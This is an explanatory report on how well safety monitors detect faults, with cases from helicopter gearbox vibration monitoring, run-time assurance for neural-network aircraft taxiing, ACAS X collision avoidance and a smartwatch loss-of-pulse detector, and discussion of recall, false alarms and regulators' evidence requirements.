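The CAA calls the cracked bevel pinion of 2002 the key test for the new system. When the engineers ran the old recordings through it, one model's score became clearly abnormal about 40 hours before the gearbox was removed. No single indicator had stood out from those of more than 100 other gearboxes, so combining indicators evidently helped. But detecting the only crack tested rules out only a recall below 5%, and the engineers knew about this crack throughout because it had helped prompt the project.

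Bristow then used the system on its fleet in two trials. The table compares its alerts with those of the monitor already on board.

| | First trial, 2006 | Second trial, 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours | 9,951 | 11,096 |
| Alerts per hour, existing monitor | 0.139 | 0.158 |
| Alerts per hour, anomaly models | 0.149 | 0.136 |
| Alerts per hour, anomaly models at a threshold of 0.98 | – | 0.053 |

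In the second trial, the anomaly models raised an alert about every 7 flying hours, or every 19 at the stricter threshold. The existing monitor's figure for that trial overstates how often its users might see alerts, because it doesn't account for a new filter. None of these figures is a false-alarm rate, because nobody established which alerts were false. The alerts also weren't independent, since a few helicopters produced most of them, often because of a faulty sensor that stayed in place for a long time.

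The CAA describes 15 example cases for each trial, a few of them from outside the trial periods. In the first set, the anomaly models found six faults that the existing monitor had missed, but five of these were in the monitoring equipment. The sixth was a possible gearbox fault that a review of the data had found before the trial began. The second set includes three cases from 2007, between the trials. In this set, the models found one more possible gearbox fault that the existing monitor had missed, and agreed with that monitor in nine cases, often giving an earlier or clearer indication.

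The word "possible" is needed because nobody confirmed damage inside any of the gearboxes. Bristow asked the manufacturer, Eurocopter, for reports on the condition of several gearboxes it had removed, but had received none by the end of the trials. The researchers instead counted an alert as correct if the operator decided that maintenance was necessary and the readings then returned to normal. This is reasonable evidence of a faulty sensor but much weaker evidence of a damaged gearbox. Every gearbox vibrates a little differently, so replacing a healthy gearbox that had an unusual vibration would also return the readings to normal.

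Engineers found physical damage elsewhere in the drive system. The models alerted on worn tail rotor bearings and on a worn bearing mount, as did the existing monitor. The models missed damage to three hinge bearings on another tail rotor, which the existing monitor had flagged. A change of grease had damaged bearings on other helicopters too, and the researchers suspected that readings from damaged bearings had got into the training data. If so, the fault was common enough for the model to learn it as normal. GE Aviation later added a model that used only shaft indicators, and it alerted clearly on the hinge bearing case.

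Other misses may have gone unnoticed, because the trials could reveal a miss only if the existing monitor, an inspection or some other check had found the fault. Nobody opened a sample of gearboxes without alerts to look for missed faults.

The evidence for the stricter threshold has a similar gap. That threshold would have cut alerts by more than 60% while still flagging 14 of the 15 example cases from the second set. But the anomaly models had already flagged most of these cases at the lower threshold, so the cases can't show what either threshold misses.

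The CAA concluded that the project had clearly shown the system to be effective and practical, and that such systems would raise gearbox monitoring to a satisfactory level. The trials support the claim that the system is practical, and they show that the models are good at finding abnormal readings and broken sensors. The only evidence that the system is effective at detecting cracks in gears is the 2002 case.

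### Work since the trials

Manufacturers adopted the approach anyway. By the time the CAA published its paper, AgustaWestland had licensed GE Aviation's system for one of its helicopters and Eurocopter was developing its own. A later industry guide, *HUMS Recommended Practice*, reports that manufacturers are investing in automated detection tools, and advises operators to understand the tools' limitations as well as their capabilities.

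The CAA has also tried to fix the missing feedback. It updated its guidance for operators, CAP 753 (now in its second edition, *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring*, 2018), after accident investigators recommended a process for giving operators detailed, timely reports on the condition of removed components. Such reports could turn past alerts into labelled examples. They would also reveal missed faults if repair shops included gearboxes removed for routine overhaul.

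Detecting a fault is also of little use if nobody looks at the data in time. After a bearing failure on the helicopter G-WNSR, the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) made two recommendations about how quickly operators collect, analyse and pass on vibration data. According to the AAIB's *G-WNSR Safety Recommendation Document*, updated in January 2026, the manufacturer has since introduced monitoring software with better diagnostics and user interface. It also tightened its control of how the bearings are made and added temperature monitoring.

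### How a monitor earns credit

Regulators ask for more evidence when maintenance decisions depend on a monitor, which they call "credit". In *PHM Standards Panel 2012*, a presentation for the FAA, Walz (2012) defines credit as approval for a monitor that "adds to, replaces, or intervenes in" accepted maintenance or flight practices. For example, a monitor might let an operator inspect a part every 100 flying hours instead of every 10. The consultancy Aerossurance reports in *Helicopter HUMS Maintenance Credit* that the manufacturer Sikorsky used monitoring data to extend the permitted lives of individual rotor hubs.

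The original American guidance is section MG 15 of an FAA circular, AC 29-2C. It covers installing the equipment, the evidence that it works well enough for maintenance credit, and the instructions for keeping it working. The current edition of the circular, *Certification of Transport Category Rotorcraft*, incorporates eight sets of changes. British guidance on offshore flying, *AMC1 SPA.HOFO.155 Vibration health monitoring (VHM) system*, still refers to the circular for maintenance credit.

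The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) no longer recognises MG 15 for certifying vibration monitors. Its replacement, in *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024), keeps the distinction between direct and indirect evidence:

- Direct evidence comes from service experience with the same or a similar helicopter, from tests in which a fault develops naturally or engineers deliberately damage a part, and from trials on the helicopter, such as unbalancing a shaft by a known amount.
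- Indirect evidence includes the technology's record in other uses, and calculations of how a fault should change the vibration.

How much evidence a monitor needs depends on its use. If it only provides extra information, it doesn't have to meet EASA's standard for vibration monitoring. If an operator needs it to satisfy a rule, such as the one for offshore flights, EASA expects only indirect evidence before approval. EASA may even approve it without alert thresholds for some components, provided the maker sets them from service data as soon as possible. A monitor used to earn credit needs direct evidence.

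Machine-learned alerts have to pass the same tests as ordinary thresholds. If the maker leaves them out of the tests, operators may use them as extra information, but may not rely on them for credit or even for deciding how to handle other alerts. (EASA's separate guidance on machine learning belongs with neural networks in aircraft.)

### What a few damaged gearboxes can show

In *Utilizing Integrated Vehicle Health Management Systems for Airworthiness Credit*, the standards body SAE International leaves it to the applicant and the regulator to decide how much evidence is enough. EASA does suggest how many damaged parts a maker should test, and it normally counts each test as one data point.

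| Consequence if the fault goes undetected | Complex monitor, standard performance | Simple monitor, enhanced performance |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 7 | 4 |
| Hazardous | 5 | 3 |
| Major | 4 | 2 |

These counts of detected faults are very small. By the method used earlier for tests with no misses, a monitor that detected all seven faults could still have a true recall as low as 65%. If it were tested on only two faults and detected both, its recall could be as low as 22%.

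EASA asks the maker to use the tests to measure how far a damaged part's indicator rises above the threshold and how much the readings vary, then to allow for the worst combination of conditions. Suppose the threshold is 10, and damaged parts in the worst conditions give readings that average 16 with a standard deviation of 2. If the readings follow a bell curve, only about one in 740 will fall below the threshold. Because each test yields measurements instead of just a catch or a miss, a few tests can support a much higher recall than their number alone could.

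The result depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. If the true value is 4 instead of 2, about one reading in 15 falls below the threshold. EASA therefore asks for safety factors to allow for the limited data.

It also requires that the monitor have several chances to detect a fault. The time between a fault becoming detectable and the part becoming unsafe must be at least three times the longest permitted interval between data reviews. With a review every 15 flying hours, this means at least 45 hours of warning. If each review had an independent 10% chance of missing the fault, all three would miss it only once in a thousand cases. But the misses aren't independent if a particular kind of crack barely changes the vibration, since each review would then miss it for the same reason.

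Deliberate damage has further limits. EASA warns that a test designed to show how fast a fault grows may be a poor test of detection, because it may use artificial damage and harsh conditions that alter the vibration. Engineers sometimes have to repeat a test because the artificial damage doesn't start the intended fault or is too severe to be realistic. The surgical robots' detector caught induced failures more often than natural ones, and a gearbox monitor could likewise catch deliberately cut gears more often than naturally damaged ones. Even a perfectly realistic test measures recall only for the faults that the engineers chose.

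After approval, the maker normally follows the monitor through a controlled introduction into service. EASA recommends that this cover at least eight helicopters, two operators, two years and 5,000 flying hours. One target is fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 flying hours, and 5,000 hours without a false alarm would be enough to show at 95% confidence that the monitor meets it.

The same 5,000 hours would probably provide no evidence about recall. EASA relaxes some requirements if damage that could lead to a catastrophic failure starts no more than once in 100,000 flying hours. At that rate, the chance of even one case during the introduction is only about 5%. EASA sets a target of identifying 100% of damaged components, but the maker calculates the percentage only if damage occurs. The maker may also accept a case that another inspection found, although it must investigate why the monitor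 raised no alert.

The false-alarm target is also easier to meet than it sounds, because EASA counts a false alarm only when an alert leads to maintenance that proves unnecessary. Alerts that someone dismisses after looking at the data fall under a separate target, which allows almost four out of five alerts to lead to no maintenance. The alert rates from Bristow's trials therefore can't be compared with the limit of one false alarm per 1,000 hours.

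### Two accidents that monitoring did not prevent

On 1 April 2009, the main gearbox of a Super Puma registered G-REDL failed off the coast of Scotland, killing all 16 people on board. The AAIB's 2011 report attributed the failure to a fatigue crack in a planet gear, one of several small gears that circle a central one. A week and 36 flying hours before the accident, engineers had found a metal particle on the gearbox's magnetic chip detector but did not recognise it as a sign that the gear was breaking up. The AAIB found that the existing detection methods, which included vibration monitoring, gave no further indication of the damage. It recommended that the manufacturer improve the gearbox's monitoring and warning systems, and that EASA research better ways to detect damage in planet gear bearings.

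On 29 April 2016, a newer model from the same family, registered LN-OJF, lost its main rotor near Turøy in Norway. All 13 people on board died. Norwegian investigators again found a fatigue crack in a planet gear at the same stage of the gearbox. It had started at a tiny surface pit and grown underneath, shedding little metal. The investigators concluded in their 2018 report that neither the maintenance procedures nor the helicopter's monitoring systems were likely to detect a crack that grew this way. One of their recommendations was that EASA set performance requirements for chip detection.

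The two misses identify a kind of fault for which recall was poor. Neither a low false-alarm rate nor success with other damaged gears would have revealed that weakness. The Norwegian investigators described the failure as one that nobody had previously anticipated or assessed, so engineers couldn't have deliberately reproduced it. The misses don't give a recall figure, because nobody has a matching count of the planet gear cracks that monitoring caught. Accidents are also a biased sample, since a fault caught in time doesn't cause one.

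EASA's current standard for credit addresses part of this problem by requiring the maker to show that a detectable stage of damage will "systematically precede the failure". A crack that grows without clearly changing the vibration would fail this requirement, but only if the maker knew such a crack was possible.

### Does monitoring only add to other safeguards?

Regulators and manufacturers can reply that a vibration monitor's recall doesn't need to be known, because the helicopter's safety doesn't depend on the monitor. Gears have design margins and limited service lives, mechanics inspect them, and chip detectors look for loose metal. A commenter on EASA's proposals argued that scheduled maintenance ensures airworthiness and that monitoring data helps by prompting earlier repairs. If so, even a monitor that catches a third of faults improves safety, as long as its alerts don't lead to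 harmful mistakes or make people less careful elsewhere.

This is a good argument for monitors without credit, and EASA's rules largely follow it. The rules require other safeguards to deal adequately with the relevant failures, whether or not the monitor works. EASA also considers it very difficult to show that a vibration monitor is reliable enough to warn a pilot to land immediately. It wants gearboxes designed robustly enough to prevent failures that would need such a warning.

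The argument is weaker for monitors with credit, because credit can let a monitor replace an inspection. The FAA's *AC 43-218* (last edited in December 2025) covers using a credited system as the "sole source" for deciding whether part of an aircraft is safe to operate. The lack of a recall measurement then matters directly, which is why regulators ask for evidence from damaged parts only when credit is involved. EASA allows a maker to do fewer tests if independent inspections continue and could detect the fault on their own.

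Even when other safeguards remain, their combined protection depends on whether they miss the same faults. Suppose a monitor misses 40% of cracks and inspections miss 10%. If the misses are independent, only 4% of cracks escape both, but if every crack that escapes inspection also escapes the monitor, 10% escape both and the monitor adds nothing. The crack in LN-OJF was hard to detect from either vibration or loose metal, so the safeguards were far from independent for that fault. An assurance case that relies on several safeguards therefore needs evidence that at least one can detect each important kind of fault.

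## Aviation: monitors around neural networks in aircraft

Gearbox monitors work alongside sturdy gears, inspections and chip detectors, but when a neural network steers an aircraft, engineers have to build the other safeguards themselves. One common approach is run-time assurance, in which simpler, well-tested software monitors the network and intervenes if something goes wrong. This lets engineers use a network they can't fully verify, as long as the monitor detects its failures.

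### A taxiing aircraft with four monitors

Cofer and colleagues, mostly at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, built an early example of such monitoring around an experimental Boeing taxiing system (*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing*, 2020).

A camera on the aircraft films the runway. A neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between its nose and the centreline (the heading error). A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network for this task with around 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

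The usual way of approving aircraft software doesn't work for a neural network. Under the standard DO-178C, developers show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else, partly by tracing the code back to those requirements. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that data, rather than written instructions, determine what a learned component does. Nobody can therefore point to the part of the network that implements a given requirement.

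The slides by Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, list four monitors:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's velocity over time to work out how far it has moved sideways. The system prefers this estimate.
- The computer vision monitor finds the painted centreline by conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
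- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the last good position. It is the last resort.
- The confidence monitor checks whether the network's input resembles its training data.

The first three estimate the cross-track error without using the network, and a selector picks whichever has the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT, so the backup changes the aircraft's speed but does not provide a second way to steer it.

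The contingency manager takes into account both the aircraft's current position and where it would stop if it braked. Suppose the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline, and the monitor estimates that it is 6.5 metres away, plus or minus 1.5 metres. It may then have only 2 metres to spare. If it is moving at 5 metres per second, pointing 10 degrees outwards, and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it will roll another 12.5 metres and drift 2.2 metres further out. This exceeds the 2-metre margin, so the HALT command should have come earlier. At half the speed, the aircraft would roll 3.1 metres and drift 0.5 metres, which is within the margin.

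Slowing down also gives the network time to recover and the monitor time to become more certain. This avoids some needless stops, and Cofer lists minimising them as a safety requirement, alongside staying on the runway. A more precise monitor would help too. If the uncertainty in the example were 0.5 metres instead of 1.5, the aircraft would have 3 metres to spare and could keep going for the moment.

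The confidence monitor helps decide when the aircraft may resume after a SLOW or HALT. If it wrongly accepts an unfamiliar image, the aircraft may speed up while the network is still failing. The position monitors would then have to catch the problem again.

### Tests with badly trained networks

The team deliberately trained networks poorly to create dangerous situations. One network learned only from morning images and had to steer at 4 p.m., while another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, a site for the wider research programme, describes the network as having a "simulated defect".

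Cofer reports neither a false-alarm rate nor recall. Even if we count the demonstrations as two independent tests, catching two dangers out of two is consistent with a recall as low as 22%. The demonstrations show that the parts work together and that the monitors can detect this type of defect at least sometimes, but not how often the monitors would stop an aircraft that was steering well.

A change in the time of day can also be a severe or a mild test. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports results for much smaller networks, which estimated the same two numbers from simulated images of a runway in Washington state. The table gives the mean squared error combined over both numbers (lower is better).

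| Trained on | Tested in the morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Using the morning network in the afternoon doubled its error, while using it at night made the error 45 times as large. A monitor that detects the nighttime failure could easily miss the smaller afternoon one.

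In the bottom row, the network trained on all four conditions still did four to six times worse at night than by day. Night images were a quarter of its training data, so a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images would be unlikely to flag them, even though the network's errors would be largest there.

Later researchers have looked for failures of taxiing networks more systematically:

- *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes a search by a Berkeley team, which varied the aircraft's starting position, the time of day and other conditions in a simulator. Boeing didn't tell the team which images the network had learned from, so the searchers couldn't aim at known gaps. They then retrained the network.
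- *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) sets out to verify that an aircraft will stay on the runway and move towards its centre. A generative model, which produces artificial images, stands in for the camera, so any guarantee depends on how well those images cover the real ones.
- *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) works out which starting positions lead to failure. The controller was especially unsafe near the edges of the runway. Its failures also differed between the left and right sides, because the camera was on the right wing.

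These searches help test monitors because they find dangers that an engineer might not think to stage. For instance, tests run only from the left of the centreline could miss failures that happen on the right. Because the searches look for failures, they find them far more often than they would occur in use. The results can show which dangers a monitor misses, but they can't give its average recall in normal operation unless someone also estimates how common each danger is.

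### What the assurance argument proves

Cofer's assurance case argues that the network may still contain surprises, but that the system around it will keep them from affecting safety. The argument has four main supports:

1. The architecture lets monitors override the network's normal operation.
2. Several different monitors watch the aircraft, and the system selects among them.
3. The selector and the contingency manager are correct, because software generated them from formal specifications along with a mathematical proof.
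4. The contingency actions keep stops to a minimum while a monitor is available.

The proof in the third step is stronger than any test, but it covers only the logic that acts on a monitor's estimate. It could show, for example, that the aircraft always receives HALT when the selected monitor reports that it is too close to the edge. If the monitor reports that the aircraft is 3 metres from the centreline when it is actually 9, the logic will work as proven and let the aircraft continue.

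The second step depends on the monitors failing at different times. The vision monitor and the network both rely on visible runway markings. In an example set on a wet runway at dusk, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists hidden or obscured markings as one cause of a taxiing aircraft leaving the runway. In those conditions, the vision monitor could fail along with the network and also give the GPS monitor a wrong correction.

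The system follows ASTM F3269, an industry standard on run-time assurance for drones, first published in 2017. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe the standard's second edition, which they were helping to write. In the standard, the part that nobody can fully verify is called the "complex function", and the backup is called the "recovery function". A safety monitor determines which of the two a switch should connect to the aircraft.

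Designers first list the conditions in which the complex function is meant to operate. For each condition, they need a monitor to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must add it or forbid operation in that condition. The monitor, switch and recovery function must also meet the assurance level that the complex function's task would normally require.

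This is a sensible way to find gaps, since a perfect backup for landing doesn't help if no monitor works in fog. But saying that a monitor can detect misbehaviour doesn't establish how often it will. The assurance level gives confidence that engineers implemented the monitor's rule correctly, but a correctly implemented rule can still miss dangers.

The gap matters less for some monitors than others. One example in the standard is a German cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves a permitted area. The danger depends on the drone's position, which is fairly easy to measure. It is much harder to write a rule that detects when a network has misunderstood an image.

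### Does a trusted backup make recall unimportant?

A monitor's recall matters even if the backup is trustworthy, because the backup acts only when the monitor raises an alarm and so can't protect against dangers the monitor misses.

Suppose a network would steer an aircraft off the runway once in 10,000 trips, and the backup prevents this in 99.99% of the cases where the monitor activates it in time.

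| Monitor's recall | Runway departures with this backup | Runway departures with a perfect backup |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 in 25,000 trips | 1 in 25,000 trips |
| 90% | 1 in 100,000 trips | 1 in 100,000 trips |
| 99% | 1 in 990,000 trips | 1 in 1,000,000 trips |

Raising the monitor's recall from 60% to 99% makes departures about 40 times rarer, while making the backup perfect barely changes the result. At 60% recall, even a backup that always worked would fail to prevent two in five departures, because the monitor would miss them.

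A better defence of run-time assurance is that engineers can sometimes derive a monitor's recall from its design. This works when the monitor directly measures the quantity that defines the danger. Suppose an aircraft is in danger when it is more than 10 metres from the centreline, and the monitor raises an alarm when its estimate of that distance reaches 7 metres. The monitor misses the danger only if its estimate is more than 3 metres too low. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 metre, this happens about once in 740 measurements.

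Engineers can measure those errors on ordinary taxi runs by comparing the monitor's estimates with measurements from accurate survey equipment, so in this case safe examples provide evidence about recall. This assumes that the monitor's errors are no worse when the aircraft is in danger, which would be false if worn markings misled both the network and the monitor. Recall also depends on how often rare large errors occur. Without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve, engineers would need about 3,000 independent measurements, none more than 3 metres too low, to show that such errors occur less than once in 1,000.

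The same reasoning could in principle justify replacing the network without retesting everything. If the monitor always alarms while the backup can still save the aircraft, it doesn't matter how the network endangered it. Nagarajan and colleagues list replacing the network this way among the standard's goals, since it would let manufacturers improve the complex function with few changes to its certification.

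That condition matters because, in Terrosi and colleagues' driving simulations, a monitor became less effective as the driving software improved. To skip retesting, a manufacturer therefore has to show that the monitor leaves enough time in every situation the new network might create, including those the old network never got into.

This derivation doesn't work for monitors that look for unfamiliar images, which can't guarantee good recall without assumptions about what those images look like. Uncertainty estimates have a similar weakness. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) presents a network whose uncertainty estimates are well calibrated and can feed into fault detection. If a calibrated network gives 95% ranges for a position, about 95% of them should contain the true position. But if one image in 1,000 were faulty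 and the network gave a confident, wrong range for every faulty image, that share would fall only from 95% to 94.9%. An ordinary calibration test would be unlikely to reveal that the network catches no faults.

Engineers can also train the switch. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, 2020) reports that a controller trained to decide when to hand over to the backup consistently did better than one designed by hand. Reinforcement learning improves a controller by trial and error, so the controller has to encounter dangers during training. A simulator can provide as many as necessary, but engineers then have the difficulty of showing that the simulated dangers resemble real ones.

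### What European guidance asks for

EASA set out what it expects to ask of machine-learning systems in the second issue of its concept paper on the subject, published in 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. It offers objectives that a manufacturer can use when seeking approval, and describes ways to meet them. Four groups of objectives bear on monitors:

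- **Operating conditions.** The applicant must define the conditions in which the whole system will operate, its limits, and the assumptions behind them. It must also describe the conditions for which it designed the learned part.
- **Inputs outside those conditions.** The safety assessment should provide for detecting such inputs and for keeping the aircraft safe when they occur.
- **Performance metrics.** The applicant should choose measures that reveal how reliable the learned part is. If the safety assessment requires numbers, these measures should give a cautious estimate of how often each type of failure occurs.
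- **Service data.** After approval, the applicant should record data that could reveal new problems or show that the design assumptions no longer hold, including data on near misses.

The paper acknowledges that detecting unfamiliar inputs is much more complicated for images than for a few sensor readings. Software can check a temperature against a minimum and a maximum, but the set of all images of a runway in acceptable weather has no such simple boundary. The paper suggests a learned detector as one option.

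The safety-assessment objectives don't set a miss rate for the detector. An applicant may still have to work one out, because the assessment must include the probability of failures that undetected bad inputs can cause. Suppose one image in 1,000 lies outside the design conditions, and the network gives misleading guidance on half of these. If the system may give misleading guidance from this cause on at most one image in 100,000, the detector can miss no more than 2% of the misleading cases. To support that claim, the detector must catch all of 149 independent misleading cases, by the method used earlier for tests with no misses.

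EASA acknowledges that linking probabilities from machine learning to a safety analysis is still difficult. It also warns that the mathematical bounds on a network's error apply to its average error. A network can have a low average error and still fail nearly every time in one type of weather. The first approvals will therefore exclude learned components that need assurance level A or B, the two highest, which apply to the most dangerous failures.

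One of the paper's examples is a landing aid that finds the corners of a runway in camera images. It switches off its guidance if it detects an unfamiliar image or estimates that its uncertainty is high. The pilot also sees an enlarged picture of the runway with the detected corners marked, and could notice if they were in the wrong place. Failing to detect an unfamiliar image needn't lead to a bad landing if the pilot looks at the picture and can see the runway.

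Another example is a newer Boeing taxiing system, which listens to air traffic control, plans a route and avoids obstacles. The crew watches it and can take over at any time. One expected benefit is that a pilot can supervise instead of steering. The pilot is then both the monitor and the backup, so safety depends partly on how often a pilot notices a mistake by a system that is usually right, which a high standard of flying skill doesn't establish.

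EASA began to turn this guidance into rules in November 2025, when it opened Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 for public comment. The notice doesn't bind manufacturers by itself. According to the concept paper, the guidance is also expected to draw on an industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which a joint group of the European body EUROCAE and SAE International was still writing when the paper came out. A common standard could mean that manufacturers don't each have to invent a method, but it would help establish a monitor's recall only if it required evidence from inputs on which the network fails.

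### An American argument for the highest assurance level

In the United States, each manufacturer works out with the FAA how its own machine learning product can meet the existing safety rules. The FAA and NASA are considering a general framework for arguing that a product meets them, called the Overarching Properties, which has three requirements. The product's specified behaviour must match what its users need, the product must behave as specified, and any part that the specification doesn't require must do no unacceptable harm.

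Paul and colleagues, at GE companies, tried the framework on a hypothetical system that lines an aircraft up with the runway after landing. The FAA sponsored their report, but the report doesn't represent FAA policy. They assumed a failure could be catastrophic, so they chose the highest assurance level, A, which EASA won't accept at first.

The design has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own filter and neural network, and the filter is supposed to block images unlike those in the training data. The flight management system compares the three results and must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten cycles in a row.

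According to the report, the filter isn't enough because a network may receive a normal image that was missing from its training data and give a wrong answer. No requirement on the network can rule this out, so the argument requires later parts of the system to handle any such failure that the safety assessment identifies. The report adds that it is hard to prove an assessment has found every failure.

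The comparison between networks detects a single bad result much better than a shared error, because networks that are wrong in the same way agree and so raise no alarm. If each of three networks is wrong on 1% of images and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong together on about 0.03% of images. If half of each network's errors come from conditions that mislead all three, such as darkness, that figure rises to at least 0.5%, or about 17 times as high.

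Using three cameras helps if a lens is dirty or a view is blocked, but it helps less if all three networks learned from similar data with the same gaps. A related requirement in EASA's paper is that applicants check whether supposedly independent parts have uncorrelated errors. That check needs examples in which at least one network is wrong, because agreement on easy images can't show how the networks behave on hard ones.

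Paul and colleagues identify where their argument needs evidence about misses, but they do not supply that evidence. Their system is imaginary, which is reasonable because they aimed to develop the form of the argument. A manufacturer with a real system would have to show how many bad images the filter stops and how many of the remaining errors the comparison catches.

### Collision avoidance and simulated danger

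In one area of aviation, collision avoidance, evaluators routinely estimate both a system's unwanted alarms and the protection it provides. The FAA developed the ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems to succeed TCAS, which airliners have carried for decades. ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems likely.

The logic of ACAS X is a set of large tables computed from a probabilistic model, not a trained neural network. Its designers modelled how two aircraft move and assigned penalties to collisions, alerts and changes of instruction. For each situation in the model, a computer worked out the action with the lowest expected penalty and stored it in the tables. Because the tables are computed from these penalties, designers can reduce unwanted alerts by raising the penalty for an alert, then check how much protection they have lost.

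Evaluators count unwanted alerts by running the alerting logic on recordings of ordinary air traffic. Nearly all of these flights passed each other safely, so most alerts on them may be unwanted. But some aircraft may have stayed apart only because an older system warned the pilots, so a safe outcome doesn't prove that an alert was unwanted.

Recorded traffic contains far too few collisions to measure protection, so evaluators simulate millions of dangerous encounters, running each one with and without the system. They count near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio is the number with the system divided by the number without it, so a ratio of 0.1 means that a tenth of the risk remains. Like the coverage that Terrosi and colleagues measured, the ratio does not improve when alerts come too late. It also includes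 near mid-air collisions that the system causes by sending an aircraft the wrong way.

An encounter model generates the simulated flights. Engineers fit it to radar recordings, which contain many aircraft passing near each other, and use it to produce combinations of speed, height and direction that bring aircraft much closer. The result can be trusted only as far as the model gets several things right:

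- how often each type of encounter occurs, such as head-on or crossing;
- how aircraft turn, climb and change speed in the last minute;
- how much error there is in the measured positions;
- how quickly pilots respond, and how often they do something other than what the system tells them.

A wrong mix of encounters can greatly distort the estimated risk. Suppose a system leaves 5% of the collision risk when the other aircraft keeps a steady course, but 50% when it manoeuvres at the last moment. If 10% of dangerous encounters involve such a manoeuvre, the overall risk ratio is 9.5%. If the true share is 30%, the ratio is 18.5%, nearly twice as high. Running ten million more simulations with the wrong share would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

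Cofer's group later moved from taxiing to collision avoidance with a neural network. According to Cofer, the goal was to keep aircraft well apart "given assumptions about traffic behavior". Unlike the taxiing aircraft, this design had a conventional avoidance system as its backup. The group then ran a flight test, which *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites.

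Danger is easier to simulate for collision avoidance than for a camera network. A few dozen numbers describe two approaching aircraft well, and engineers can compare the simulated values with radar recordings. A runway image contains thousands of pixels, and a simulator has to reproduce glare, rain, worn paint and camera faults. Testers of camera networks can use the ACAS X method, but they first need evidence that their simulated images cause the same mistakes as real ones.

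## Medical devices: a smartwatch that detects loss of pulse

In a cardiac arrest, the heart suddenly stops pumping blood. The person passes out within seconds and can't call for help, so survival depends on someone else noticing. *Detecting cardiac states with wearable photoplethysmograms and implications for out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2024) reports that about 4.4 million people a year have an arrest outside hospital, and that up to 75% of these have no witness. Around Seattle, 20% of people survive a witnessed arrest and 4% survive an unwitnessed one, according to Shah and Sunshine's *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (2025).

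Google built a learned monitor that calls an ambulance when a smartwatch can no longer detect its wearer's pulse. Google launched it in Europe in September 2024 and published the tests in *Nature* in 2025. The US medical regulator, the FDA (2025), cleared it for sale that February.

Google's researchers had to imitate loss of pulse in people, whereas designers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems can simulate danger on a computer. Sunshine, who is also an anaesthesiologist, says in Google's *The Pixel Watch 3 keeps a finger on the pulse* that "we can't just invite someone to a lab and have their heart stop". The team stopped the blood flow to volunteers' arms with an inflatable cuff.

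### From a lost signal to an emergency call

The watch shines green light into the wrist. Each heartbeat pushes blood through the small vessels there and changes how much light scatters back, so a light sensor can follow the pulse. A motion sensor records whether the wrist is moving. From these signals, the watch reaches an emergency call in six steps:

1. The software looks for a sudden, large drop in the pulsing part of the green-light signal while the wrist is still.
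2. A neural network estimates from both sensors the probability that the pulse has just stopped.
3. The watch turns on more lights, including infrared, and makes them stronger, in case a weak pulse remains.
4. If it finds none, it vibrates and asks whether the wearer is OK. A tap cancels this check-in, and so does any movement or pulse that the watch detects.
5. After 15 seconds without a response, it plays a loud sound and starts a 20-second countdown. The wearer can still cancel by tapping, but moving the wrist no longer works.
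6. It calls the emergency number, plays a recorded message and shares the wearer's location.

Google designed the first three steps to take less than a minute, so the call should start within about a minute and a half of the pulse stopping. Shah and Sunshine say the chance of survival falls by 7% to 10% for each minute without resuscitation.

The check-ins remove most false alarms. In one study they appeared 16 times, and the wearers cancelled all but one. They probably reduce recall only slightly, because an unconscious person can't tap a watch. Movement is a greater risk to recall, because people in cardiac arrest sometimes gasp or jerk, which could stop the first step from triggering or cancel the first check-in.

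The engineers developed the algorithm on two sets of recordings. The first contained over 100,000 hours from hundreds of people going about their lives, none of whom lost their pulse. The second came from 99 people whose pulse was stopped with a cuff. All the network's examples of pulse loss were therefore simulated, and if it learned to recognise something peculiar to cuffs, a recall test that also uses cuffs couldn't reveal the problem.

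### One false call in 21 years of wear

The researchers counted false alarms by having hundreds of people wear the watch during everyday activities. Shah and Sunshine report one errant call in over 21 person-years across two studies. HospiMedica's *smartwatch algorithm detects cardiac arrest*, a trade report on the *Nature* paper, gives the exact figure, 21.67 user-years.

These safe examples probably contain no hidden cardiac arrests, since at the worldwide average rate the chance of even one in 21.67 person-years is about 1%. A bigger limitation is that there was only one false call, so the 95% interval for the false-call rate runs from one every 4 person-years to one every 860.

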